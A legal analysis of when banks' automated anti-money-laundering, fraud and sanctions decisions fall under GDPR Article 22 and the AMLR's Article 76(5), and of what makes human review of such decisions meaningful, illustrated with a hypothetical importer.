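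**An alert that an analyst must examine.** The importer's four large payments trigger an alert, and nothing happens to her until an analyst has looked at it. This is clearly outside Article 22. The software has taken a decision in the Dutch sense, but an examination by the bank's staff does not significantly affect her. The comparison with SCHUFA supports this conclusion, because a low credit score there nearly always led to refusal, whereas most alerts turn out to be false. The answer could change if the bank holds her money while the alert awaits review, or if a closed alert stays on file and raises her score the next time.

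**A high-risk label that triggers more questions.** The questions alone are not enough to bring the case under Article 22, since giving the bank invoices and a description of her new buyer takes the customer an afternoon. Whether the label itself falls under Article 22 is disputed, because it lasts. Mike distinguishes missing out on a single transaction from a flag that changes a person's standing in a system and determines what they can obtain later, and would apply Article 22 to the flag. The Dutch concern about repeated checks supports this view.

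The bank can reply that anti-money laundering law requires closer checks on high-risk customers. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that people are not readily "significantly affected" by a correct consequence that the law prescribes for everyone in their position. But it was thinking of a reasoned decision that the person receives and can challenge, and the importer will probably never see her rating. The rating probably still falls outside Article 22 if it leads only to periodic questions, but probably falls within it if it automatically bars her from services, or puts her on a list of customers to drop.

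Suppose the bank's software stops the importer's payment to a supplier because the supplier's name resembles one on a sanctions list. Comparing names may not be profiling, since the software checks who someone is and does not predict how they will behave. The bank still cannot avoid Article 22 on that ground, because the article covers all automated processing and mentions profiling only as an example.

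When software stops a payment immediately and an analyst reviews the match only later, the stop is a fully automated decision. The dispute is then about whether the delay is significant. A one-hour hold on an invoice due next week surely is not significant, but a three-week hold on a payment that a supplier needs before shipping could make the customer lose the order. The case law does not establish where the line falls between the two.

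If the match is correct and the system freezes the money without anyone reviewing it, the freeze has a legal effect, even though the law required it. The Dutch authority treats an automated tax assessment the same way. The bank therefore cannot argue that there was no decision and has to rely on an exception to the prohibition.

**A temporary account block** is more serious than a stopped payment because it can prevent the customer from paying anyone. Under European guidance that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, the factors are whether a decision can considerably affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effect is prolonged, and whether it leads to exclusion. A block on one card that she can lift by confirming a purchase on her phone would hardly qualify. A block on her whole business account for several days probably would, even under the strict Nuremberg test,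 because she could not open another account in time to pay her rent.

Blocking an account or payment can fall outside Article 22 if a person is involved before the block. In 2022 the Spanish data protection authority found no violation by the dating app Grindr, whose employees analysed automated signals before they blocked accounts. Mike doubts that companies can count on such a finding since the SCHUFA judgment, particularly if they handle millions of items a day. Fraud systems that must act before a payment leaves the bank often leave no time for an employee to review it first. A bank that involves people only afterwards, as some in the ECB's workshops did, cannot claim that a person made the decision, so it can only argue about how long the block lasted and what it prevented.

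**An account closure** is the clearest case on effects, because it ends a contract. The remaining question is whether a person made the decision. The decision is automated if a system closes accounts automatically when a document is 60 days overdue, however simple that rule is, but it is human if an analyst reads the file and reaches a view on it.

Whether a decision counts as automated is disputed when an analyst follows the model's recommendation almost every time. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the recommendation itself could be the decision. However, the Court of Justice was partly concerned with a gap in protection that arises when two companies each hold half of the information, and a bank that builds its own model has all of it. A court might prefer to find that the analyst's review was not meaningful, in which case the customer would still win.

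If the importer traded through a company, the bank would be ending the company's contract, not hers. She would then have to show that the closure significantly affected her personally, which should be possible if she owned a one-person firm but much harder if she were a minority shareholder.

An employee usually decides whether to file a suspicious transaction report. When that happens, the report is outside Article 22 because it does not rest solely on automated processing. Whether Article 22 would cover a report that software files by itself is disputed. The customer's legal position does not change when the financial intelligence unit receives the report, and the unit makes its own assessment.

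But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that sharing risk flags with other authorities, which may act on them, readily counts as a significant effect. It also cites Dutch rulings on ride-hailing drivers, in which serious accusations counted as a significant effect partly because they could lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence. A report of suspected money laundering is at least as serious an accusation. A bank that plans to file reports automatically should assume that Article 22 applies, even though the customer is unlikely ever to raise the point because of the tipping-off ban.

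**A fraud score from another company.** The SCHUFA judgment applies most directly here, provided that the vendor is a controller, as SCHUFA was. For example, a vendor might score payments from 0 to 100. The importer's bank refuses payments that score above 90, sends those between 60 and 90 to an analyst and lets the rest through. If her payment scores 95, the vendor's score determines the outcome and is itself an automated decision. If her payment scores 70, the score is one piece of information for the analyst. Another bank may set different thresholds, so the same score for the same payment could have a different legal status there.

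Banks and vendors can at least manage this form of Genicot's problem, because the vendor can require its customers by contract to disclose their thresholds. In a dispute, the German presumption would help the importer considerably. If the bank refuses her payment within seconds of receiving a score, the vendor has to show that something other than the score caused the refusal. But she can use the presumption only if she finds out that the score exists. The man in the German case had a letter from SCHUFA listing every score it had sent, whereas the importer may not even know which company scored her payment.

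## When the law allows an automated decision

The bank can make an automated decision about the importer only under one of three exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR. The decision must be necessary for entering into or performing a contract between her and the bank, EU or national law must authorise it, or she must have given her explicit consent.

The bank needs this exception on top of its legal ground for processing her data.

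### Consent and contract

Consent is valid only if the customer can refuse it, and later withdraw it, without being penalised. A bank cannot offer that choice for a check it has to make on everyone, since a customer who refuses sanctions screening cannot have an account. But it can sometimes let the customer choose how the check is done. If the importer may either let the app compare her face with her passport or show the passport to an employee at a branch, her consent to the app is probably freely given, as long as the branch is not much slower or more expensive. Offering a choice of method would make little sense for transaction monitoring, because a money launderer would pick the one less likely to catch them.

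The contract exception depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The authorities make some allowance for volume, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may have no practical way to sift them by hand. A large bank could make a similar argument about payments, but hardly about account closures, which are far fewer.

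Fraud checks on instant payments are the best case for this exception. EU law gives banks ten seconds to deliver an instant payment in euros, and no analyst can review a payment in that time. When the importer orders one, an automatic check that refuses the payment if it looks like theft is arguably part of the service she asked for. The argument does not cover a block that lasts for days, because an employee could review the case within hours.

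Money-laundering checks fit the contract exception badly because the bank makes them to comply with the law, not to provide what the customer signed up for. Closing an account is neither entering into a contract nor, on an ordinary reading, performing one. The contract must also be with the person the decision affects. If the importer trades through a company, the bank has no contract with her that could justify an automated decision about her as the company's director. The bank also never has a contract with a supplier whose name resembles an entry on a sanctions list.

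Under Article 22(3), a bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22(4) restricts the use of sensitive data under all three exceptions. The bank may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. Facial images become sensitive data when software processes them to identify someone uniquely. The restriction therefore covers an app that rejects the importer because her face does not match her passport, and the bank could not rely on the contract exception alone.

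### Authorisation by law

The exception for decisions that a law authorises suits compliance much better. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. But the recital refers to decisions that a law "expressly" authorises, so a general duty to monitor customers is probably not enough. The law must also apply to the controller that takes the decision.

The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply to automated decisions based on contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must instead lay down "suitable measures" of its own. The wording alone would let a legislature choose quite different safeguards, but the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA judgment that the measures must include at least the same three rights for customers. They must also oblige the controller to use appropriate statistical methods and to guard against errors and discrimination.

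### Article 76(5) of the AMLR

From 10 July 2027 obliged entities will have a law that addresses automated decisions directly. Article 76(5) of the European Union's AMLR allows them to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or from processes involving AI systems, on three conditions:

- The systems may process only data obtained under Chapter III of the AMLR, the chapter on customer due diligence.
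- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious transaction report.

The conditions apply to common decisions as follows.

| Decision | Human intervention required | Explanation and challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account or refusing to | Yes | Yes |
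| Keeping or closing an account | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction for someone without an account | Yes | Yes |
| Raising or lowering the level of due diligence | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a payment from an existing account | No | Yes |
| Reporting a suspicion | No | No |

Where Article 76(5) requires human intervention, the bank must provide it in every case. Under Article 22(3) the customer has to ask for it.

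The rule on due diligence levels could be the most expensive one for banks. If a model moves the importer from medium to high risk overnight and the software then asks her for more documents, the request alone would not usually bring the case under Article 22. But Article 76(5) appears to require that a person be involved, because the bank has increased its due diligence measures. A bank with five million customers may change thousands of ratings in a night. Staff could approve changes proposed by the model, but employees who approve thousands a day are unlikely to be intervening meaningfully.

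The right to an explanation belongs to the "customer", whereas rights under the GDPR belong to the person whose data the bank processes. A company can be a customer, so if the importer trades through one, the company can ask why the bank closed its account, which it could not do under the GDPR. A rejected applicant should also count as a customer, because the listed decisions include refusing to enter into a relationship "with a customer". Directors, shareholders and suppliers are not customers, so they would have to rely on the GDPR.

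### What the article adds to Article 22

Article 22 prohibits only decisions based solely on automated processing. If an analyst intervenes meaningfully before the bank closes an account, the decision is not solely automated, so the bank does not need permission for it under Article 22. Article 76(5) therefore seems to authorise something that Article 22 does not prohibit for the decisions that matter most to customers.

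The authorisation does affect decisions that need no human intervention. The AMLR requires human intervention in decisions on "occasional" transactions, meaning those outside a continuing relationship, but not in decisions on payments from an existing account. The bank may therefore let software stop the importer's payment to her supplier on money-laundering grounds, even if the delay affects her significantly. Without Article 76(5), the bank would need another exception. Article 76(5) also allows software to file suspicious transaction reports by itself. The legislature evidently regarded a report as a decision under Article 76(5), since it would otherwise have had no reason to exclude reports from the right to an explanation.

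The authorisation may also cover scores that count as automated decisions under the SCHUFA judgment. A bank could cite Article 76(5) as the authorisation for its own risk rating. But if it closes an account based on that rating, it also has to show that the analyst intervened meaningfully, which will be hard if analysts nearly always follow the rating.

A vendor that scores payments as a controller cannot use Article 76(5) unless it is itself an obliged entity. It usually has no contract with the importer and has not asked for her consent. If its score counts as an automated decision, it may have no exception to rely on unless national law provides one.

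Article 76(5) would have a much larger effect if "subject to" human intervention meant that the system could decide first and an employee could check afterwards. The bank could then close the importer's account on Monday and review the closure on Thursday. The wording does not rule this out, but this reading fits the stated aim poorly, because a later review can correct a mistake but cannot ensure that the original decision was accurate. In the meantime, the importer may have missed a rent payment. Until AMLA or a court settles the point, it is safer to involve the employee before the decision takes effect.

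Article 76(5) also restricts decisions that Article 22 does not, because it covers any decision that results from a process involving an AI system, not just those based "solely" on automation. That seems to include a closure by an analyst who read a language model's summary of the file.

Article 76(5) probably regulates every anti-money laundering decision made with automation or AI, and authorises the fully automated ones among them. A bank might argue that the article only grants a permission, so its conditions, including the limit on data, do not apply when an analyst makes the decision and the bank needs no permission. But then a bank could escape the other two conditions by meeting the one on human intervention, and it is hard to see why the legislature would have written three.

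Its safeguards for fully automated decisions look weak. The importer can obtain an explanation of a stopped payment and challenge the decision, but she has no express right to have a person review the case, which is part of the minimum in SCHUFA. A bank can solve this by having an employee handle every challenge. The customer has none of these protections when software files a report automatically. The bank would have to argue that the tipping-off ban justifies the restriction and that the financial intelligence unit makes its own assessment.

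### A model that uses device and web data

The restriction to due diligence data may cause more trouble for developers than the rule on human intervention. Suppose the bank's monitoring model uses the importer's payments, an identifier for the phone she logs in with, and text from her shop's website. Phone identifiers can be useful because a criminal who controls ten accounts may log in to all of them from one phone, and the payments alone might not reveal the connection.

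Whether the bank may use these data depends on what "obtained pursuant to Chapter III" means. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only the information the chapter requires banks to collect, such as proof of identity, ownership details and the purpose of the account, and the transactions they must monitor. This reading would exclude the phone identifier and the website text.

On a broader reading, it covers anything the bank collects to carry out its due diligence. The website text would qualify if the bank looked at the site to check that the importer really sells furniture. The results of a news search for links to crime would also qualify. The phone identifier probably would not qualify if the bank collected it to keep logins secure. Copying it into the monitoring system later does not change how the bank obtained it. The bank could start collecting the identifier for due diligence,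 but would have to show that due diligence requires it. A browsing history bought from a data broker would be very hard to defend on either reading.

The broader reading seems more workable, because due diligence depends on the risk and no legislature could list every relevant fact in advance. But it should not let the bank relabel whatever data it already has as due diligence information. A reasonable test would be whether the bank can identify the due diligence question that each input helps to answer, and whether it collected the input for that purpose.

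Even the broader reading may exclude some of the bank's own records, because the duty to report suspicions is in Article 69, outside Chapter III. Taken literally, the limit would prevent a model from using the fact that the bank reported the same customer last year, although the model could still use the payments that led to the report.

The limit applies only to the data that the systems process. An analyst may still look at the phone records, which the model cannot use, even where the model would assess them more consistently.

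Banks may respond by moving device data into a separate fraud system. Article 76(5) does not obviously apply to software that protects customers from theft, but the bank cannot rely on the article's authorisation for such software either. It would have to rely on the contract exception or national law instead. The separation would also fail if a fraud alert led the bank to close the account for suspected money laundering, because the closure would result from a process involving both systems.

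### The rules until July 2027

The current EU directive on money laundering contains no permission like the one in Article 76(5). Until July 2027, a bank that wants to rely on authorisation by law has to find it elsewhere, mainly in national law.

National laws differ. Article 40 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation, but not if they are based on profiling. A Dutch bank might rely on Article 40 when software rejects an expired passport, but not when a risk score leads to a refusal. The Dutch data protection authority interprets profiling so broadly that Article 40 would not cover even a decision based on a simple cash threshold.

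EU sanctions regulations require banks to freeze the funds of listed people, and a bank might argue that this duty authorises an automatic freeze. The argument is reasonable when the match is correct, although the regulations do not expressly provide for automated decisions. It is weak when the software has wrongly matched a customer to someone on the list. The bank can largely avoid the question by having the software hold the payment for an hour or two while an employee checks the match, since a delay that short is unlikely to affect anyone significantly.

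A bank without a national authorisation should have a person decide on refusals and closures. It will then meet much of what Article 76(5) of the AMLR requires from 2027. It still needs to check its models' inputs before then, because a model that is lawful today may use data that the AMLR excludes.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change Article 22. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with listed exceptions. The proposal would instead allow a decision to be based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. It would also loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

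The Commission's reason is legal certainty, according to the recitals reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The recitals add that a controller that can choose between several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. This safeguard is modest because it compares automated systems only with each other, not with human review. A Council note of 1 June 2026 on the state of the negotiations records the Commission's position that the package is not meant to weaken protections.

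European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposes both changes. In *Beyond Simplification*, it objects that the new structure turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, so that automated decisions could come to seem normal. The change in structure might influence a court in a close case, but both structures allow the same decisions. The Commission's wording is clearer in one respect, because it rules out the view, rejected in SCHUFA, that Article 22 applies only when somebody invokes it.

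EDRi's objection to the looser contract exception is stronger. It argues that necessity would depend on how a company designs its service. A bank could close its branches, build an app with no staff behind it, and then call automated refusals necessary because the service has no other way to decide. The Commission could answer that the decision itself must still be necessary for the contract and that customers keep their rights under Article 22(3). But a bank always has to decide whether to accept a customer, so requiring only that the decision be necessary would rule out very little.

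The looser test also conflicts with the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, under which it matters whether less intrusive means exist. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they oppose a narrower definition of personal data and quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that any changes must "actually clarify obligations and bring legal certainty". The change to the contract exception only partly meets that standard, because it would establish that having an employee available to make the decision does not rule out automation, but not what a company must show instead.

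Business groups have defended the package mainly on grounds of competitiveness. FEDMA's June 2026 statement, *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise*, urged the Council to take the time it needed rather than sacrifice competitiveness for speed. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplifying the GDPR. On Article 22, the business argument would be that a company should not have to prove that no employee could do what its software does. That argument has some force for a small payment firm that cannot staff a review team overnight.

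The new wording would probably change little for money-laundering checks. From July 2027, a bank will need human intervention to refuse or close an account under the AMLR, whatever the contract exception allows. The effect would be larger for credit decisions and for fraud checks outside the AMLR.

The package would make it easier to use biometric data to verify identity, but the Commission did not propose to change Article 22(4). A face-matching app that rejects customers without human involvement would still need their explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

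### Progress of the negotiations

The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, first moved away from the Commission's version of Article 22 and then moved partly back towards it. Its first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026, appeared to drop the Commission's change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The proposal to amend Article 22, which seemed to have been dropped in March, returned in the Council of the EU's third compromise text, dated 21 May (*EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026*, 2026). The text restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. But it also appeared to keep the looser contract exception, at least in a recital under which a company may automate a decision that a person could also take.

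The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, reports that the fourth compromise left that version of Article 22 unchanged. It also records complaints from many governments that the Commission had supplied no impact assessment. The note's long list of simplifications to the GDPR does not mention Article 22, so the Council presidency may have regarded its version as a minor clarification.

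The Council agreed its negotiating position, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). White's account of the position covers personal data, AI training and cookies but not Article 22, so the wording from May and June can indicate but not confirm what the governments agreed on automated decisions.

The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiating only once Parliament has a position, which it did not yet have when White wrote on 22 October. A joint draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees came out in late June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Parliament's final position could still differ, since *Ranking*, an analysis by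 the Austrian privacy group noyb, counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy.

The EU's heads of state and government had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. On 19 November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The existing Article 22 was still in force in early December 2026, so a bank that designs a system around the looser contract exception is relying on a rule that may never take effect.

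## What makes human review meaningful

Suppose an analyst approves a system's recommendation to close the importer's account. The closure falls outside Article 22, and from July 2027 satisfies Article 76(5) of the AMLR, only if the analyst meaningfully reviewed the recommendation rather than just clicking "approve".

Neither regulation explains what makes a review meaningful. The main guidance is still the Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, issued before the EDPB replaced it. Under those guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result does not count as a reviewer.

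The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, expanded these few sentences into a practical guide. The March consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), also covers working time, screen design and monitoring. The authority published the final version that July. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it stressed that human intervention should not be merely symbolic.

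### Authority, competence, data and time

A reviewer has authority only if they can overrule the system in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, and advisers could correct its results. But their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check and that staff would have to explain themselves. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advisers rarely overruled the algorithm. A bank creates the same problem if an analyst can agree with the model in one click but needs a written justification and a team leader's signature to disagree.

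A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the system. An analyst should know what trade payments normally look like, which inputs affect the score most, and how often the score is wrong. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation went further, saying that meaningful intervention is impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

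Requiring analysts to understand how a model reached its score seems too strict for most alerts. An analyst can read an importer's invoices and judge whether four large payments make sense for a furniture business without knowing how a neural network scored them. The case for the requirement is much stronger when the score is the only evidence, for example when a model links a customer to a fraud ring through a pattern in thousands of logins. An analyst who cannot test that link has only the score to review.

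The reviewer needs access to the underlying data, and ideally to facts the model did not have. The Dutch data protection authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent but that a person would quickly recognise as a typing error. It also warns about the order in which information appears on screen. A red risk score at the top of the file can shape how the reviewer reads everything below it.

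There is no minimum time for a review, because checking a passport's expiry date takes seconds and tracing payments through six accounts can take a day. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers a review less meaningful the less time the reviewer has, and it sees daily targets as a warning sign. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives EU institutions more specific advice. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and two independent reviewers for decisions with legal effects. The checklist is a self-assessment tool and does not bind banks.

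The EDPB's recent work suggests that these conditions may not be sufficient. In 2025 it published draft guidelines on how the GDPR applies alongside the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens*, a note by the law firm BCLP, explains that under the draft, Article 22 covers the automated removal of content if no person is meaningfully involved, or if a person is involved but "draws strongly" on the algorithm's recommendation. Meta objected that the draft would require human review "at an operationally impossible scale". The EDPB adopted the final text, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), on 17 September 2026.

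The SCHUFA judgment uses the phrase "draws strongly", and a qualified analyst with full power to disagree may still draw strongly on a good model. If courts apply the phrase literally to reviewers inside a bank, the analyst will have to reach a view on the evidence, not merely have the power to do so. The EDPB may clarify this in joint guidelines on the AI Act and data protection law. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) promised them for 2026, but they had apparently not appeared by early December.

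### Proof that reviewers overturn outputs

A bank also has to be able to prove that its reviews are meaningful. The Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst) ran into this problem after the 2024 advice on its selection software, when the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) followed up. According to the tax office's response, one of the authority's three serious concerns was that human intervention after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the office could not yet show that it was. The authority urgently requested a plan for testing the software by 1 December 2025.

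How often reviewers disagree with the system is the obvious evidence of whether their review is meaningful. The Dutch authority and the EDPS both recommend tracking this, and a very low rate is suspicious. According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. As with the refusal rate in SCHUFA, though, a high rate of agreement may only mean that the system is accurate.

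The rate at which analysts disagree with the model is more informative when the bank has an independent estimate of the model's errors. Suppose that 2% of the model's recommendations are wrong and an analyst approves 500 in a row. The analyst has probably let through about ten mistakes, and the chance that there were none is roughly 1 in 24,000 if the cases are independent. Even a 2% rate of disagreement would not show that the analyst disagreed in the right cases.

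Planting errors is a better test of reviewers than measuring how often they disagree with the model, because the overall rate of disagreement doesn't show how many mistakes they catch. In what the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls mystery shopping, the organisation adds misleading data or wrong outputs to the queue and checks whether reviewers notice. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens. A bank could plant files in which the model recommends restricting an innocent customer and count how many its analysts catch, provided that nobody acts on the results.

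Mike cites the legal scholar Claudio Sarra for a stricter standard, under which a decision counts as automated unless the company can show that a person intervened specifically and materially, in a way that would have altered the outcome. Placing the burden of proof on the company seems right, because only the company has the records. But the standard cannot require the reviewer to have changed the result, because then a decision could never count as human when the reviewer agreed with a correct recommendation. It makes more sense to require the company to show that the reviewer examined the specific file and would have decided differently if the evidence had supported a different outcome.

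The Court of Justice gave its most detailed account of how to review automated matches in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger data. EU law requires authorities to compare this data with police databases and risk criteria. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, a speech about the Court's judgments, notes that five out of six people the systems identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court therefore required a person to review each match before the data go to law enforcement. Reviewers need clear and precise rules, the authority must keep records of each review, and the human result takes precedence over the automated one.

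The judgment interprets a directive on passenger data and does not bind banks. But sanctions screening is very similar because it also compares large numbers of people with official lists and produces mostly false matches. A bank that meets the Court's requirements would have most of the evidence it needs to defend a human decision under Article 22.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Uber had a review procedure but could not prove that it was meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The case closest to bank compliance concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber's software flagged unusual behaviour. Uber said that its risk specialists then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. The district court had accepted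 this explanation in 2021 and found no automated decision.

The appeal court disagreed and considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, largely for lack of evidence. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and the drivers had not had a chance to give the reviewers their account before the decision. Mike describes the missing element as a demonstrable human contribution that determined the outcome of the specific case.

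In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles. A bank's internal risk rating is a similar output.

In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to provide the information the appeal court had ordered, plus €4,000 for each further day. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023) reports that Uber again said human teams had reviewed the decisions, and that it wanted to protect trade secrets.

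The rulings matter to banks because many would describe their procedures as Uber did. Having two reviewers did not help Uber, since it could not show what either had contributed. A bank in the same position would want a record of which analyst reviewed the file, which documents they opened, what the customer had said, and why they agreed with the system. That record has to exist before the dispute starts, because an analyst who closed 300 accounts last year will not remember the importer's.

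The drivers had no hearing, and a bank would find that defect harder to remedy. An analyst can routinely ask the importer for invoices and the purpose of a payment, but cannot tell her that the bank suspects money laundering. She can therefore correct a factual mistake but cannot answer the suspicion itself. A court should take this legal limit into account, but the limit would not excuse a bank that asked her nothing.

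### Experiments on over-reliance

People often accept a computer's answer even when they have the skill to see that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions, some of them wrong, that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers reported that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%.

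Explanations do not necessarily help reviewers. In a 2021 experiment summarised by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other studies found that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly on difficult tasks, so the effect seems to depend on the explanation and the task.

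For the largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Participants each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job, and earned money according to how well an applicant they had chosen had performed. One group of 460 decided without AI recommendations. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" system that took both into account and strongly favoured men.

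The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still equally likely to follow either system, and human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because some participants overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

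In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The study covered hiring and lending decisions rather than money-laundering alerts, and 13 volunteers is a small sample, but the result suggests that warning staff about a biased model will not be enough to correct the bias.

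*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Hinz, 2025) reports a more favourable result from a field experiment with a large European savings bank. Some customers received investment advice from AI alone, and others received advice on which a human banker had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse by overriding it. Customers were also more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, though not because they thought the banker made it better. This second finding is a reason for caution in compliance, because an analyst's name on a decision may make the importer less inclined to challenge it, even if the analyst added nothing.

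### An analyst clearing alerts against a quota

None of these experiments reproduced a compliance department, where people review similar cases all day and rarely learn whether they were right. Both features probably make over-reliance worse.

A quota makes it harder for an analyst to disagree with the model. An analyst who must clear 60 alerts in seven working hours has seven minutes for each. If it takes 25 minutes to gather enough evidence to overrule the model, doing so four times takes 100 of the day's 420 minutes. The analyst can make up the time only by looking less closely at the other 56 alerts or by agreeing more often. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, management put volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

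A bank should also measure analysts' disagreement separately for outputs that lead to a refusal, a block or a closure. Analysts reject the great majority of money-laundering alerts because most are false. This does not prove independent judgment, because an analyst who rejects weak alerts may still never question a strong one. Analysts face more trouble for missing a criminal than for restricting an innocent customer, so they may find it nearly impossible to overrule a score of 97 out of 100. If analysts reject 95% of all alerts but follow every recommendation to close an account, the review of closures is probably not meaningful.

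A quota may be compatible with meaningful review if it covers only simple alerts and excludes cases that an analyst chooses to investigate further. It should not apply to decisions to end a customer relationship. The bank could also have analysts decide some cases before they see the model's output, as both the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the EDPS suggest. This takes longer, but it shows how much the output influences their decisions.

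### A payment that must arrive within ten seconds

Instant payments in euros are too fast for a person to make the first decision. On a Friday evening, the importer orders an instant transfer of €18,000 to a new supplier. The bank's fraud model has a second or two to score it. The score is above the threshold, so the software refuses the payment.

Later review cannot make that refusal a human decision, so the bank has to argue that its effect was not significant or that an exception applies. The bank can strengthen both arguments by limiting what the software may do on its own.

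The software should refuse only that payment and leave the account open. The importer could then confirm the transfer in the app, if the concern is that her phone was stolen, or use another method. The bank could also offer to send the money as an ordinary transfer, which normally does not have to arrive until the end of the next business day. That would give an analyst time to review it first.

A person should decide separately on any longer restriction. If the bank wants to block the account over the weekend, an analyst with the power to lift the block should examine the case within hours. Instant payments run day and night, so a review team that works only on weekdays would leave the importer without access to her money until Monday. A bank that cannot staff the weekend could have the block expire automatically after a few hours unless an analyst confirms it.

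The analyst's decision also has to take effect in the software. If the importer tries again after the analyst has cleared her and the model rejects the payment a second time, she has gained nothing from her right to human intervention. The bank needs a way to let that payment through. Someone on duty also needs the authority to switch off a rule that suddenly rejects hundreds of legitimate payments, which the EDPS calls "stop-the-line" authority.

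With these limits, a single refusal will often have no significant effect, and in those cases Article 22 will not apply. If it does apply, for instance because the supplier cancels the order, the bank can rely on the contract exception for theft checks, as long as the importer can reach someone who can reverse the refusal. For money-laundering checks, the bank can rely on Article 76(5) from July 2027.

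### An AI agent that investigates the alert

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the last. Given the alert about the importer's four payments, an agent could retrieve her account history, look up the buyer in a company register, search the news and write a report. It could then recommend closure, and an analyst could approve the recommendation.

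"Closure" here can mean closing the alert or closing the importer's account. If the agent recommends closing the alert as false, the importer is unaffected and Article 22 does not apply, even if the analyst barely reads the report. The bank would still have to satisfy its anti-money-laundering supervisor that it had not dismissed a real suspicion. If the agent recommends closing her account, the decision has legal effects, and the bank must show that the analyst's review was meaningful.

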